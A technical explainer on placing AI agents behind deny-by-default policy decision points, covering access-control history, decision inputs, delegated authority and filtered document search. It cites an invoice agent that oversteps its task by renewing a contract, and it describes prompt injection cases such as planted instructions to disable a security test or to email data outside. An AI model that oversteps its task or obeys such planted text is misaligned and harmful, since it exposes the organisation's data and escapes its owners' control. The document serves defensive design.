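# Deny-by-default policy decision points for AI agent access to enterprise data

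## What a policy decision point is and why AI agents are put behind one

A policy decision point (PDP) is a service that decides whether a requester may perform a given action on a given resource. Separate code, the policy enforcement point (PEP), intercepts each request before it reaches the data and sends the PDP a description of it. The PDP evaluates that description against the organisation's written rules and returns a decision, in the simplest case allow or deny, and the PEP then lets the request run or stops it. Network engineers were already using this split in the late 1990s. Companies now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The PDP then decides whether a particular agent, acting for a particular person, may read or change particular data at that moment. Under a deny-by-default policy, it denies any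 request that no written rule permits, including requests nobody foresaw.

### Agents and tool calls

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and escalates anything odd. Conventional software applies fixed validation rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing, all at software speed. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that developers cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

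A language model on its own only produces text. To search a document store or query a database, it produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives it arguments. In an example from *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the arguments are a search text and a limit on the number of results. Some calls also carry a target, such as a web address or a file path. Surrounding software reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Many organisations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources through a defined interface.

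The model can therefore affect things only through the software around it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* bases its whole argument on this fact and concludes that the check belongs where the software turns the model's text into a real request.

### Why the model's choice is not enough

The best-known reason for putting AI agents behind a policy decision point is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a document in a shared folder. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the planted text as one stream of tokens, and AWS concedes that language models do not reliably separate commands from data. OpenAI describes a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository containing instructions to install an unapproved package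 and disable a security test. The attacker in such a case needs no password, because the agent already has an account.

An agent can also overstep its assigned task by mistake, without any attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which is not part of the agent's job.

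The damage either problem can do depends on what the agent's account can reach, which is often too much. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) observe in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that non-human identities (service accounts, access keys and now agents) outnumber people many times over and that organisations govern them worse. Teams create them outside the usual hiring and leaving procedures, give them standing permissions and never review them. An agent that runs on a forgotten service account can read everything that account can. Even a well-managed account can have more access than a task needs. AWS gives the example of a customer-service agent that looks up one customer's data while handling another customer's session.

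None of these accounts includes a failure rate, and AWS sells the kind of gateway it recommends. But the argument holds even if the rate is low, as long as nobody can set a reliable upper limit on it when an attacker chooses part of the input.

### The parts and their history

The standard vocabulary comes from XACML, an access-control language that the standards body OASIS first issued in 2003. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines the decision point as the component that evaluates the applicable policy and the enforcement point as the component that requests decisions and enforces them. Two further parts supply what the decision point needs:

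- The policy information point is the source of attributes, meaning facts about the requester, the resource, the action or the circumstances. A staff directory that holds each person's department could serve as one.
- The policy administration point is where people write the rules and make them available to the decision point.

In an agent deployment, the enforcement point is often a gateway on the network between the agents and the tools they call. It sends the decision point a description of the call, known as the decision input. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, the decision input contains the organisation, the caller's identity and role, the tool, its arguments and target, and a few counters about recent calls. One sample rule in the paper lets a role call only one search tool and one document-fetching tool, and another limits the role to three calls a minute.

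OASIS meant its shared policy language to solve a management problem. Vendors ship general-purpose platforms with the widest possible privileges, and each customer then has to narrow them by configuration. A large enterprise does this separately for its mail, remote access and other systems, while several departments each own part of the policy. This makes the policy expensive and unreliable to change, and nobody can see in one place which safeguards are in force. AI agents make this problem worse because one agent may access a dozen of these systems during a single task.

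The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" are older than XACML. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines both for controlling admission to network resources. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) is the published version, under the same title. An ISO standard has the same two parts but calls them the access decision function and the access enforcement function. XACML is still under revision, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2024) is a committee draft.

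NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, August 2020) took the terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point" from XACML and made them part of a wider security doctrine. Zero trust means not trusting a requester on the basis of its network location or an earlier login. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which signals the enforcement point to open or close the path to the resource. The *Glossary* to a later NIST practice guide broadens the policy information point to supply telemetry as well as attributes. The doctrine already covers applications and other non-human requesters, so agents need no new category.

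An airport shows why the placement of a check matters. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the gate area beyond it is treated as trusted. NIST calls that area an implicit trust zone and points out that the checkpoint cannot apply further policy to people who have passed it. Moving the check closer to the resource shrinks the zone. If an agent is checked only when it opens a database connection, every later query falls inside the zone. Checking each query prevents this.

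### The principles underneath

The design rests on ideas from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. An expert panel reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that existing defences kept outsiders out but did little against a malicious user with a legitimate account. The panel wanted a system that let each program access data and other programs only in ways authorised for the user it was running for. AI agents pose nearly the same problem, because an agent also has a legitimate account and acts on someone's behalf.

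The panel's answer was the reference monitor: the idea that the system validates every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that implements it:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
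3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

A Honeywell system of the time failed the last two requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions, including reliable identification of all users at all times, protected communications and working hardware.

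The second requirement looks the hardest to meet for agents. Anderson thought that even 1972 hardware could support a secure query system, as long as the system checked every reference to the database, trustworthy people built the software, and users could run queries but not write general programs. An agent with only a search tool and a document-fetching tool is roughly like one of those users. If it also has a command shell, it can write programs, and a check on named tools no longer covers everything it can do.

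Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation, which restates the second requirement, means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Under least privilege, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The principle behind deny-by-default is fail-safe defaults, which they state as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel.

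Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule permits it. This is safer in a large system, where people will fail to think properly about some objects. Faulty code in such a system tends to refuse access it should allow, and somebody soon notices. If the system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, faulty code tends to allow access it should refuse, which may go unnoticed in normal use. With agents, wrong refusals can go unnoticed too. A person who is wrongly refused complains, but an agent may try another tool or return a less complete answer, and its user may never learn of the refusal. Deny-by-default is still safer, but with agents somebody has to read the log of refusals to find these mistakes.

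### Roles, attributes and relationships

The rules come in several styles. Under role-based access control, an organisation attaches permissions to a role, such as analyst or physician, and each person gets the permissions of their roles. Auditors can follow this easily, but Darapaneni and colleagues object that it cannot express why somebody needs access. If the physician role may read patient records, a doctor can open any patient's file, including those of patients outside her ward. Attribute-based access control adds conditions on the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Such a rule might release a record only to the patient's treating physician, and only while she is on shift and using a hospital computer. Organisations tend to use roles to grant broad access and attributes to decide each request. XACML treats a role as one more attribute.

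Relationship-based rules derive permission from recorded links between people and objects. For example, if a team owns a folder, its members may read the documents in it, and no one has to write a rule for each document or person. These rules overlap with attribute-based rules because an attribute can record a relationship. The attribute "treating physician" is one example. OASIS gives another, the common privacy rule that people may read records about themselves.

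The source of an attribute matters a great deal with agents. An example rule from AWS, written in its open-source policy language Cedar, permits a bulk discount when the customer's tier is platinum and the order is for at least 50 items, except for limited-edition and seasonal products. The tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but the model chooses the quantity and product types in the tool call. The rule can therefore deny the discount every time the call lists 49 items, but it cannot check whether a customer asked for 50 when the call lists 50.

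### Prompts, tool code and logins

Writing an agent's limits into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model, is simpler than running a separate decision service. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt cannot be an enforcement point. A prompt yields "probabilistic compliance rather than deterministic mediation", cannot be formally verified against arbitrary hostile input, and leaves no evidence that a policy decision took place. The paper still supports using such instructions as a first filter, because they can reduce the number of forbidden calls that the enforcement point has to stop.

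A check inside the tool does give a real guarantee for that tool, because it runs regardless of what the model produces. AWS objects that security logic scattered across many tools becomes hard to audit and manage, which is also the complaint behind XACML. OpenAI's advice is somewhat different. It recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, with payment thresholds in the payment system and protections against unsafe changes in the repository. Separating the decision from its enforcement can reconcile the two positions, because the check can then sit beside the data while the rules stay in one place. It also seems wise to keep the resource's own authorisation switched on behind a gateway, so that a request the gateway wrongly allows still faces a second check.

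Permissions fixed at login keep an agent out of every system that its account cannot enter, and they add no work per request. But they cannot respond to anything that happens after login, such as a change of task or a poisoned document. NIST warns against assuming that all requests after a login are equally valid, and Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an authority check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. NIST does allow access to be granted per session, based on an evaluation made "sometime recently", but an agent can do a lot between that evaluation and a later request.

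AWS considers two more options and judges both inadequate as the main control. Hard-coding the workflow removes the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a language model. Requiring human approval for each step takes away the agent's autonomy and tires the approvers.

A decision point can guarantee consistency. With a policy language such as Cedar, the same request under the same policy gets the same answer, no matter how persuasive the text given to the model is, and auditors can examine the rules without understanding the model. AWS calls its gateway a checkpoint that the model cannot circumvent, but the same article limits enforcement to tool traffic that passes through the gateway. If somebody forges the agent's identity, Darapaneni and colleagues write, "the policy decides correctly on false premises". The rules can also be wrong. For example, one of the faulty policies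 that AWS prints permits a discount when the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which covers every order size.

A correct rule also doesn't establish whether a request is part of the agent's task. The subscription renewal, for example, would pass any rule that checked only the vendor and amount. Once the decision point allows a read, it can't control what the agent does with its copy of the data. OpenAI therefore regards permission to analyse customer records as incomplete until another control limits where the data can go.

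## How a request travels from the agent to an enforced decision

Suppose that Dana, a finance analyst, asks her company's AI assistant why supplier costs rose in the third quarter. The assistant makes three tool calls to find out. It searches the document store for "supplier price increase", runs an SQL query that totals invoices by supplier, and fetches the contract of the supplier whose costs rose most. Under deny-by-default, none of these may run until a decision point has allowed it. Each goes through the same steps:

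1. Interception: the enforcement point catches the tool call before the tool runs.
2. Authentication: the enforcement point establishes which agent is calling and which person it is acting for.
3. Decision input: the enforcement point translates the call into a description that the decision point can evaluate.
4. Attributes: one of the two looks up further facts, such as the document's classification.
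5. Evaluation: the decision point compares the description with the policy.
6. Answer: the decision point returns allow or deny, sometimes with conditions attached.
7. Enforcement: the enforcement point runs the call, changes it or refuses it.
8. Record: the system logs the request and the decision.

### Establishing who is calling

With each MCP call, the assistant's software sends an access token, a signed statement from the company's login service. Its entries, called claims, give the user, client program, issuer and expiry time. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft standard for putting MCP tools behind a decision point, requires the enforcement point to check the token's signature, issuer, intended audience and expiry before relying on any claim.

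The token should identify Dana and the assistant separately. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that if the assistant borrows Dana's credentials, nobody can tell its log entries from hers. They also warn against reading the caller's identity from the message itself. If the policy service trusts a name that the agent's framework writes into a header, the agent is in effect choosing its own identity. In their system, a running program gets a credential based on properties it cannot choose, such as where it runs. The credential lasts only minutes, and the program presents it when it opens the connection. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds this system, and they explain its design but do not measure its results.

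### Building the decision input

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body best known for its login protocols, has standardised the exchange between enforcement point and decision point. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a decision input with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context, which describes the circumstances. For Dana's document fetch, it could look like this:

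```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "dana",
                "properties": { "department": "finance" } },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "document", "id": "contract-4471",
                "properties": { "classification": "confidential" } },
  "context":  { "agent": "finance-assistant",
                "task": "q3-cost-review" }
}
```

If the policy permits the fetch, the decision point can answer with a single field:

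```json
{ "decision": true }
```

The specification does not prescribe a policy language or how the decision point works internally, so a company can in principle replace one vendor's decision point with another's and keep its enforcement points. OpenID Foundation members approved it as final in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The specification is not specific to AI, and Logius, the Dutch government's IT agency, has adapted it for public bodies in the *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*.

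The specification does not cover how to translate a tool call into these fields, which can be done in more than one way. *Updated COAZ proposal*, a message on the working group's mailing list, gives the example of a file-fetching tool. The enforcement point could ask whether the user may call the tool with this file name as its argument, or whether the user may read this file. The message favours the second question. That question suits deny-by-default well, because a rule about reading contract-4471 then covers every tool that can read the contract.

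The tool-based question is easier to generate automatically, and AWS uses it in its AgentCore gateway. The tool name becomes the action, the gateway is the resource, and the arguments go into the context. A rule about one document then has to check the arguments of each tool that can fetch it.

Tulshibagwale and Olivier's draft lets each tool carry its own mapping, a set of short expressions that fill each field from an argument or a token claim. One mapping can produce several checks. For a tool that copies a file, the draft has the enforcement point request read access to the source and write access to the destination, and the copy runs only if the decision point allows both. The mapping comes from the server that offers the tool. If a developer maps the wrong argument, the decision point will apply its policy correctly but to the wrong file. The draft recommends that gateways check whether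 a mapping is well formed, but that check can miss this kind of error.

This part of the standard is unfinished. The draft dates from February 2026, and in July *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two successors, a general mapping framework and a separate MCP binding that gives every MCP method a default mapping. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* specifications page still lists both as working group drafts. A company can build on the decision interface now, but the MCP mapping will probably change.

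Some of the fields in Dana's example, such as the contract's classification, appear in neither the tool call nor the token. Gazitt and colleagues explain that many decision points store no such data and rely on the enforcement point to send every attribute the policy uses. Others fetch the attributes themselves. Having the enforcement point send them keeps the decision point simple, but an enforcement point that is faulty or has stale data can then send the wrong classification and get a request allowed that should be denied.

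Sending more data to the decision point also reduces privacy. The text of Dana's SQL query may contain account numbers, so somebody has to decide how much of it the decision point receives. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that deny-by-default gives no protection here. Exposing one more field to the policy causes no refusals, so nobody notices it.

### What the model can alter

Once the decision input is assembled, its fields all look alike, but they are not equally trustworthy. In Dana's case they come from these sources:

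| Field | Source | Can the model alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| User and department | Access token | No |
| Agent and task | Token issued when the task started | No |
| Action | Mapping for the tool that the model called | Only by calling another tool |
| Document ID | Argument in the tool call | Yes |
| Classification | Document store's catalogue | Only by naming another document |

A good rule often combines the two kinds of field, as AWS's bulk-discount rule does. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives another example, which permits a refund if the token names the user as John and the amount in the tool call is below $500. (The stated requirement is "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500.) The model can write any amount in the call, but the refund tool will pay out that same amount, so a false figure can't get around the limit.

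Other arguments only describe the request. In one of Tulshibagwale and Olivier's examples, an agent fetches a customer record and supplies the customer's ID and the number of the support case it is working on. Only the ID determines which record comes back, so a model under an attacker's influence can write whatever case number makes the request look legitimate. In the decision input, this model-supplied number appears next to the agent's identity, which comes from the token. A rule should therefore rely on the case number only if the decision point can check that the case exists, concerns this customer and belongs to this user.

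### Delegated authority

Dana's assistant acts on authority that she has delegated to it, and it should not be able to do everything she can. The usual principle is to take the intersection:

effective right = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task allows

Say Dana may read supplier contracts, the invoice tables and her department's salary budget. The assistant also serves the marketing team, so its own permissions cover contracts, invoices and marketing plans. The task, a review of supplier costs, allows contracts and invoices. The assistant can read for Dana only what all three allow, which is contracts and invoices. It cannot open the salary budget, which she may read but its own permissions don't cover, or the marketing plans, which she may not read. If the policy decision point checked only the assistant's permissions, Dana could use the assistant to read the marketing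 plans. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its wide authority for someone who has less.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, describes how to compute a limit on what an agent may do during a task. Someone writes one template for each kind of task, so the number of templates doesn't grow with the number of runs. A template for a reconciliation job, for example, might allow it to read three named tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system keeps only the permissions that the template, the user and the agent service all have in common, then applies any rules set by the data's owner. The resulting limit lasts as long as the task, perhaps ten minutes, and the agent can request less than it allows but never more.

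This works well for a nightly reconciliation, which is Silverlock's example. Dana's question, "why did supplier costs rise last quarter", is harder because nobody wrote a template for it, so the system has to work out a scope from the question itself. Some systems do this by matching the meaning of the task against the available scopes.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may make that selection, and that cryptography only prevents later steps from widening it. Text planted in a contract cannot influence the selection if it happens before the assistant has read any documents, but the model can still misjudge what Dana needs.

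Most ordinary access tokens carry scopes in the style of OAuth, the common standard for delegated access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists what a scope such as "files.read" leaves out: the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, a limit on the number of calls, and expiry when the task ends. The paper calls the result authority drift, meaning that the permission that takes effect at the tool is broader or lasts longer than the one the user granted.

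Drift gets worse when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose Dana's assistant hands the SQL work to a second agent that needs only the invoice tables. OAuth's token exchange can record the chain from Dana to the assistant to the second agent, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording the chain does not narrow the access being delegated. The exchange itself does not work out the smaller scope, though Silverlock notes that the server issuing the token can narrow it if its policy provides for that. Delegation can also carry conditions, as in an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026) where an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the corporate network.

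The intersection does not yet work well for an assistant that several people share. If Dana and a colleague use it in the same channel, it may summarise for Dana a contract that the colleague has no right to see, then draw on that summary when answering the colleague. Limiting the assistant to what both may read is safe but makes it much less useful. Silverlock suggests labelling every retrieved item with the authority under which the agent obtained it, but says he is not comfortable claiming that anyone can build this end to end today.

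### Answers beyond allow and deny

The decision point's standard answer is true or false, but it can also include information such as reasons, a demand for a stronger login, or obligations. An obligation is something the enforcement point must do as a condition of the decision. For example, the decision point might allow Dana's SQL query only if the enforcement point masks the bank-account column.

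The final specification lets an enforcement point decide what to do when it does not understand the extra information in an allow decision. Gazitt and colleagues say that it "MAY choose to reject the decision", so it may also run the query without masking the data. A separate obligations profile would require it to carry out every attached action, but the OpenID Foundation lists that profile as a draft too. Until the profile is final, the sensible setting is to refuse any request whose conditions the enforcement point does not recognise.

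A decision point can also have the enforcement point rewrite a request's arguments. Oathpost, a system Animesh Shaw built and describes in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, can, for example, have an access key removed from a call before the call goes out. Rewriting lets useful requests proceed, but allowing them is safe only if the rewrite is correct. Oathpost evaluates each request with two independent policy engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules fail. However, it takes the rewrites from just one engine and does not compare them, so this check would miss a fault that left the key in place.

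*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), another working group draft, treats the need for human approval as a special kind of denial. If the contract requires a manager's approval, the decision point returns false, along with a notice that Dana's side can request access by a given deadline. The enforcement point submits the request and receives a handle for tracking it. The assistant can then stop, and another process can pick up the handle hours or days later. Once the manager approves, the enforcement point sends a new decision input, and the fetch runs only if the decision point now returns true. This second evaluation matters because Dana may have changed departments while the request was waiting.

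The approval must also apply only to what the manager saw. In McGuinness's design, the decision point issues a protected token or an identifier that links the request to the original denial, so nobody can substitute another document along the way.

Silverlock limits approvals more strictly. In his model, a person can approve a risky action within the task's ceiling, but anything outside it requires a newly authorised task, isolated from the old one. McGuinness's profile is meant for cases where the authority does not exist yet, and it lets the caller resume where it stopped, which is more convenient for Dana. Silverlock's rule is safer if an instruction planted in a document prompted the request, because the new task does not start with that document in its context. Both approaches fail if tired approvers stop reading the requests, as Silverlock recalls happening with Windows User Account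 Control.

### Enforcing and recording the decision

The request must not change between approval and execution. If the enforcement point gets approval for contract-4471 and then rebuilds the call from newer model output, it may fetch a different contract. Silverlock therefore has the enforcement point finalize the complete request before the decision, including every argument that affects its scope, and then execute exactly what the decision point approved. Existing protections against stolen tokens do not cover this. DPoP, for example, requires the client to prove with each request that it holds a key, but the proof covers only the HTTP method and address, not the tool's arguments.

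If the decision is deny, the enforcement point returns a protocol error, which the agent's software cannot mistake for an empty search result. How much the error should explain is a matter of judgement, because a precise reason helps an honest agent correct its request but also shows a manipulated one which restriction to work around. The specification by Gazitt and colleagues shows one reason for administrators and a vaguer one for users.

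Observe mode is the only setting in which a denial doesn't stop a request. The decision point still evaluates and records every request, but the enforcement point runs them all. Operators use this mode to find out what a new policy would break. Oathpost reads the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller claims, because otherwise an agent could turn off enforcement for its own requests.

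Oathpost writes the record before it sends the answer, so no allowed call can run without a record. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody with full control of the database could still rewrite the whole chain undetected, unless the operator keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

Silverlock wants each log entry to help investigators by naming the task, person, agent, resource and outcome, and whether the operation read, created, changed or deleted data. He does not accept the model's own account as a substitute, because the text that misled the model can also distort that account. The log need not contain whole prompts or documents, and including them would make it another store of confidential data.

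### Four places to intercept a call

An organisation can put the enforcement point in several places, and each gives it different information:

- A library in the agent's own process wraps each tool function. It has every argument but no network destination, and developers have to build it into the agent.
- An MCP gateway receives the tool name and arguments from any agent that connects through it. Agents need no changes, but the gateway handles only MCP traffic.
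- An egress proxy sits on the agent's route out to the network. It works even for agents whose code the operator does not control. It receives a web address and the body of the request, without the tool's definition.
- A hook is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. It receives whatever tool name and input the coding agent reports.

For Dana's document fetch, a library or an MCP gateway would already have the document ID, while a web proxy would have to find it in the request to the document store.

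Companies often use several interception points at once and expect a policy to work the same way at each. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw tested this on Oathpost, which has all four. He sent up to 1,540 test requests through each one to the same decision point. Wherever an interception point other than the library could carry a request, he compared its decision, verdict on each rule, any rewrites and log entry with the library's. All 1,865 comparisons in each run matched. He found one defect, in the hook, where a preliminary check failed on a few unusual inputs and the hook didn't send them to the decision point.

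Many requests did not get as far as a comparison, because the interception point could not pass on everything the policy needed:

| Interception point | Could not carry | Because of the product | Only because of the test adapter | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0% (baseline) | – | – | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway | 78% | 21% | 57% | 91.8 ms |
| Egress proxy | 24% | 24% | 0% | 54.7 ms |
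| Hook | 77% | 21% | 56% | 43.9 ms |

The test adapters are code that feeds requests into each interception point. Shaw had not configured the MCP and hook adapters to supply network destinations, which accounts for most of their gap. Without that limitation, the three would fall short by similar amounts. However, he inferred the split from the source code and did not test the missing paths. The percentages also depend on his choice of requests, more than half of which concerned network destinations.

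The products' limits matter more for delegated authority. None of the three could pass on a credential's expiry time, and an ordinary web request has no field for a chain of delegation. A rule that limits how far Dana's authority can be delegated could therefore work in the library but have no effect at the proxy.

Missing information can also weaken a deny-by-default policy without anyone noticing. If a call arrives without a destination, Oathpost's decision point treats a list of permitted destinations as not applicable, so the list does not stop the call. The log records that the rule did not apply, but someone has to read the log to find out. Shaw advises operators to check that every rule they rely on can take effect at each interception point they deploy.

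He also deliberately broke the interception code to check whether his tests would detect the fault. When he made it drop the arguments from requests, comparing decisions and other results missed 97 of 217 affected cases, because the current policy did not depend on the lost arguments. Only comparing the original call with the request that reached the decision point revealed them. A company that tests its enforcement points by checking whether requests are correctly allowed or denied could miss the same fault until it adds a rule that needs the missing argument.

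All of this comes from one system, Oathpost. Shaw built it, wrote its tests and ran them on a single laptop with invented requests and no real coding agent. The latencies include the time taken to write the log entry. They are better evidence for how the four rank by speed than for the latencies a company would measure on its own servers.

### Keeping the decision point away from the agent

If the decision point runs on the same machine as the agent, an agent that gains control of the machine can rewrite the policy. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the decision point, the policy and the users' keys on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials. The agent can submit requests but cannot read or change the policy.

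This protects the decision but does not enforce it. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict, which the software running the agent is supposed to enforce. A library in the agent's process has the same weakness, and Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest common arrangement because whatever compromises the agent may also compromise the check. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep the passwords and keys for the company's systems on the separate host too. That host then adds the credentials to allowed calls and forwards them itself. An agent that bypasses the check, for instance through a built-in command shell, has no key to the document store.

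aiAuthZ also ties each tool call to a recent message from a person. Dana's software signs her question with her secret key, together with the time and a number that is valid only once. Each tool call must then refer to the latest verified message in the session. If someone else writes in a shared channel that the finance director has approved a payment, the claim carries no authority, because the director's key did not sign it.

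Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With aiAuthZ in place, no attack reached its tool. He acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the policy reserved those tools for the owner and he ran every attack as a non-owner.

Kodathala's comparison on nine reconstructed incidents is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not the identity behind each message blocked four. In the other five, someone impersonated the owner to use a tool that the owner legitimately needs. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison shows the value of the identity check within his design but does not rank the design against other products.

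The identity check does not help when a planted instruction causes a call under the right person's name. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, aiAuthZ used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that the attacker's text had induced. The same list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. If Dana's assistant opens a supplier's contract that contains hidden instructions to email the invoice data to an outside address, the resulting call carries Dana's verified identity, and only a rule about recipients can stop it.

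## How searches, database queries and document fetches are checked

A rule about calling a tool needs one decision per call. Reading is harder to control, because one permitted call can return thousands of items with different permissions. Dana is allowed to use the search tool, and so is her assistant when acting for her. But the document store also holds merger plans, personnel files and other departments' contracts, and some of these mention supplier prices. The decision input for her search can't list the documents it will return, because nobody knows which they are until the search runs.

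The enforcement point can check each returned item with the decision point, or the policy can be built into the search so that it returns only permitted items. Checking each item works for a single contract but not for a table of ten million invoices, so Dana's three calls need different checks.

### Searching under a permission filter

Assistants often search by meaning. Software splits each document into passages, called chunks, and a model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The search also turns Dana's question into a vector and returns the nearest chunks, whether or not she may read them. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested this on three invented departments sharing one store, with 300 questions from people in one department about another department's documents. Without a permission filter, 98% to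 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with a filter, none did. The filter also worked against 90 prompt injections, because the wording of a question doesn't affect it.

The filter can run before or after the search. *VADER* (2026), a paper on filtered vector search, defines pre-filtering as removing every item that fails the condition and then searching exhaustively through the rest. Post-filtering means searching everything and then removing the results that fail. Post-filtering is easier to build because the search engine doesn't have to handle permissions, but Darapaneni and colleagues consider it insufficient on its own. By the time the filter runs, the store has already returned any forbidden chunks, and a single bug can let them reach the model.

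Post-filtering also loses results. Suppose Dana may read 5% of the store and relevance is independent of permission. Of the 10 nearest chunks, she may read 0.5 on average, and the chance that she may read none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To expect 10 permitted chunks, the system has to fetch 10 / 0.05 = 200. The smaller the share, the worse this gets:

| Share the user may read | Permitted chunks in the top 10, on average | Chance of none | Chunks to fetch to expect 10 |
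|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% | 10,000 |

Even a fetch of 200 chunks returns fewer than 10 permitted ones about 45% of the time. The system has to fetch roughly 310 to be 95% sure of getting at least 10 permitted chunks.

In practice, relevance and permission are related. A finance analyst mostly asks about finance documents, which she is allowed to read, so more of her results pass the filter. Fewer pass when she asks about another department's business. *CHSR-RRF* (2026) reports an extreme case from a school search system that filters by curriculum rather than permission. About 76% of its unfiltered results were out of scope. Filtering after the search scored zero on every measure of retrieval quality, while applying the same filter before the search scored 0.55 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1.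 The zero is suspicious because about a quarter of the results should have passed the filter, so something else may have contributed to it.

Arceo and Narsing measured the loss on a database that can only filter afterwards. Their system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed. Recall, the share of the best permitted chunks that the search finds, was 1 with 100 chunks in the store, 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Under independence, the size of the store makes no difference by itself, so presumably each user's share shrank as the store grew. No forbidden chunk got through at any size. But the agent can't tell a search that missed nearly everything from one that had nothing to find, so Dana may hear that the company has no documents on supplier prices.

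Pre-filtering avoids this, but it can slow the search down or make it miss results. Comparing a question with millions of vectors takes too long for routine use, so vector databases use approximate indexes. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. If most vectors are off limits, many of the routes to the permitted ones run through forbidden ones. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) tested ACORN, an index designed for filtered search, on queries where fewer than 0.1% of the vectors qualified. On average, ACORN found between 4% and 6% of the nearest qualifying vectors.

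When only a small share of the vectors is permitted, the system can skip the index and compare the question with every permitted vector (exact search). The same paper does this when at most 1% of the vectors qualify and uses its own index method otherwise. On one million vectors, filtered queries took an average of 0.26 milliseconds with this combination, compared with 0.67 with the index method alone and 1.57 with exact search alone. On ten million vectors, the combination took 3.65 milliseconds and exact search took 22.7.

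Dana's 5% is too large for that shortcut but small enough that most of an ordinary search is wasted. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, define an inflation factor as the number of stored vectors per permitted vector. For Dana it is 20, so the search has to consider 20 times as many candidates to keep its recall. They also fitted a formula to measured search times. For one million vectors and a typical setting of 100 candidates, it predicts that Dana's search will take about 15 times as long as a search of an index holding only her documents.

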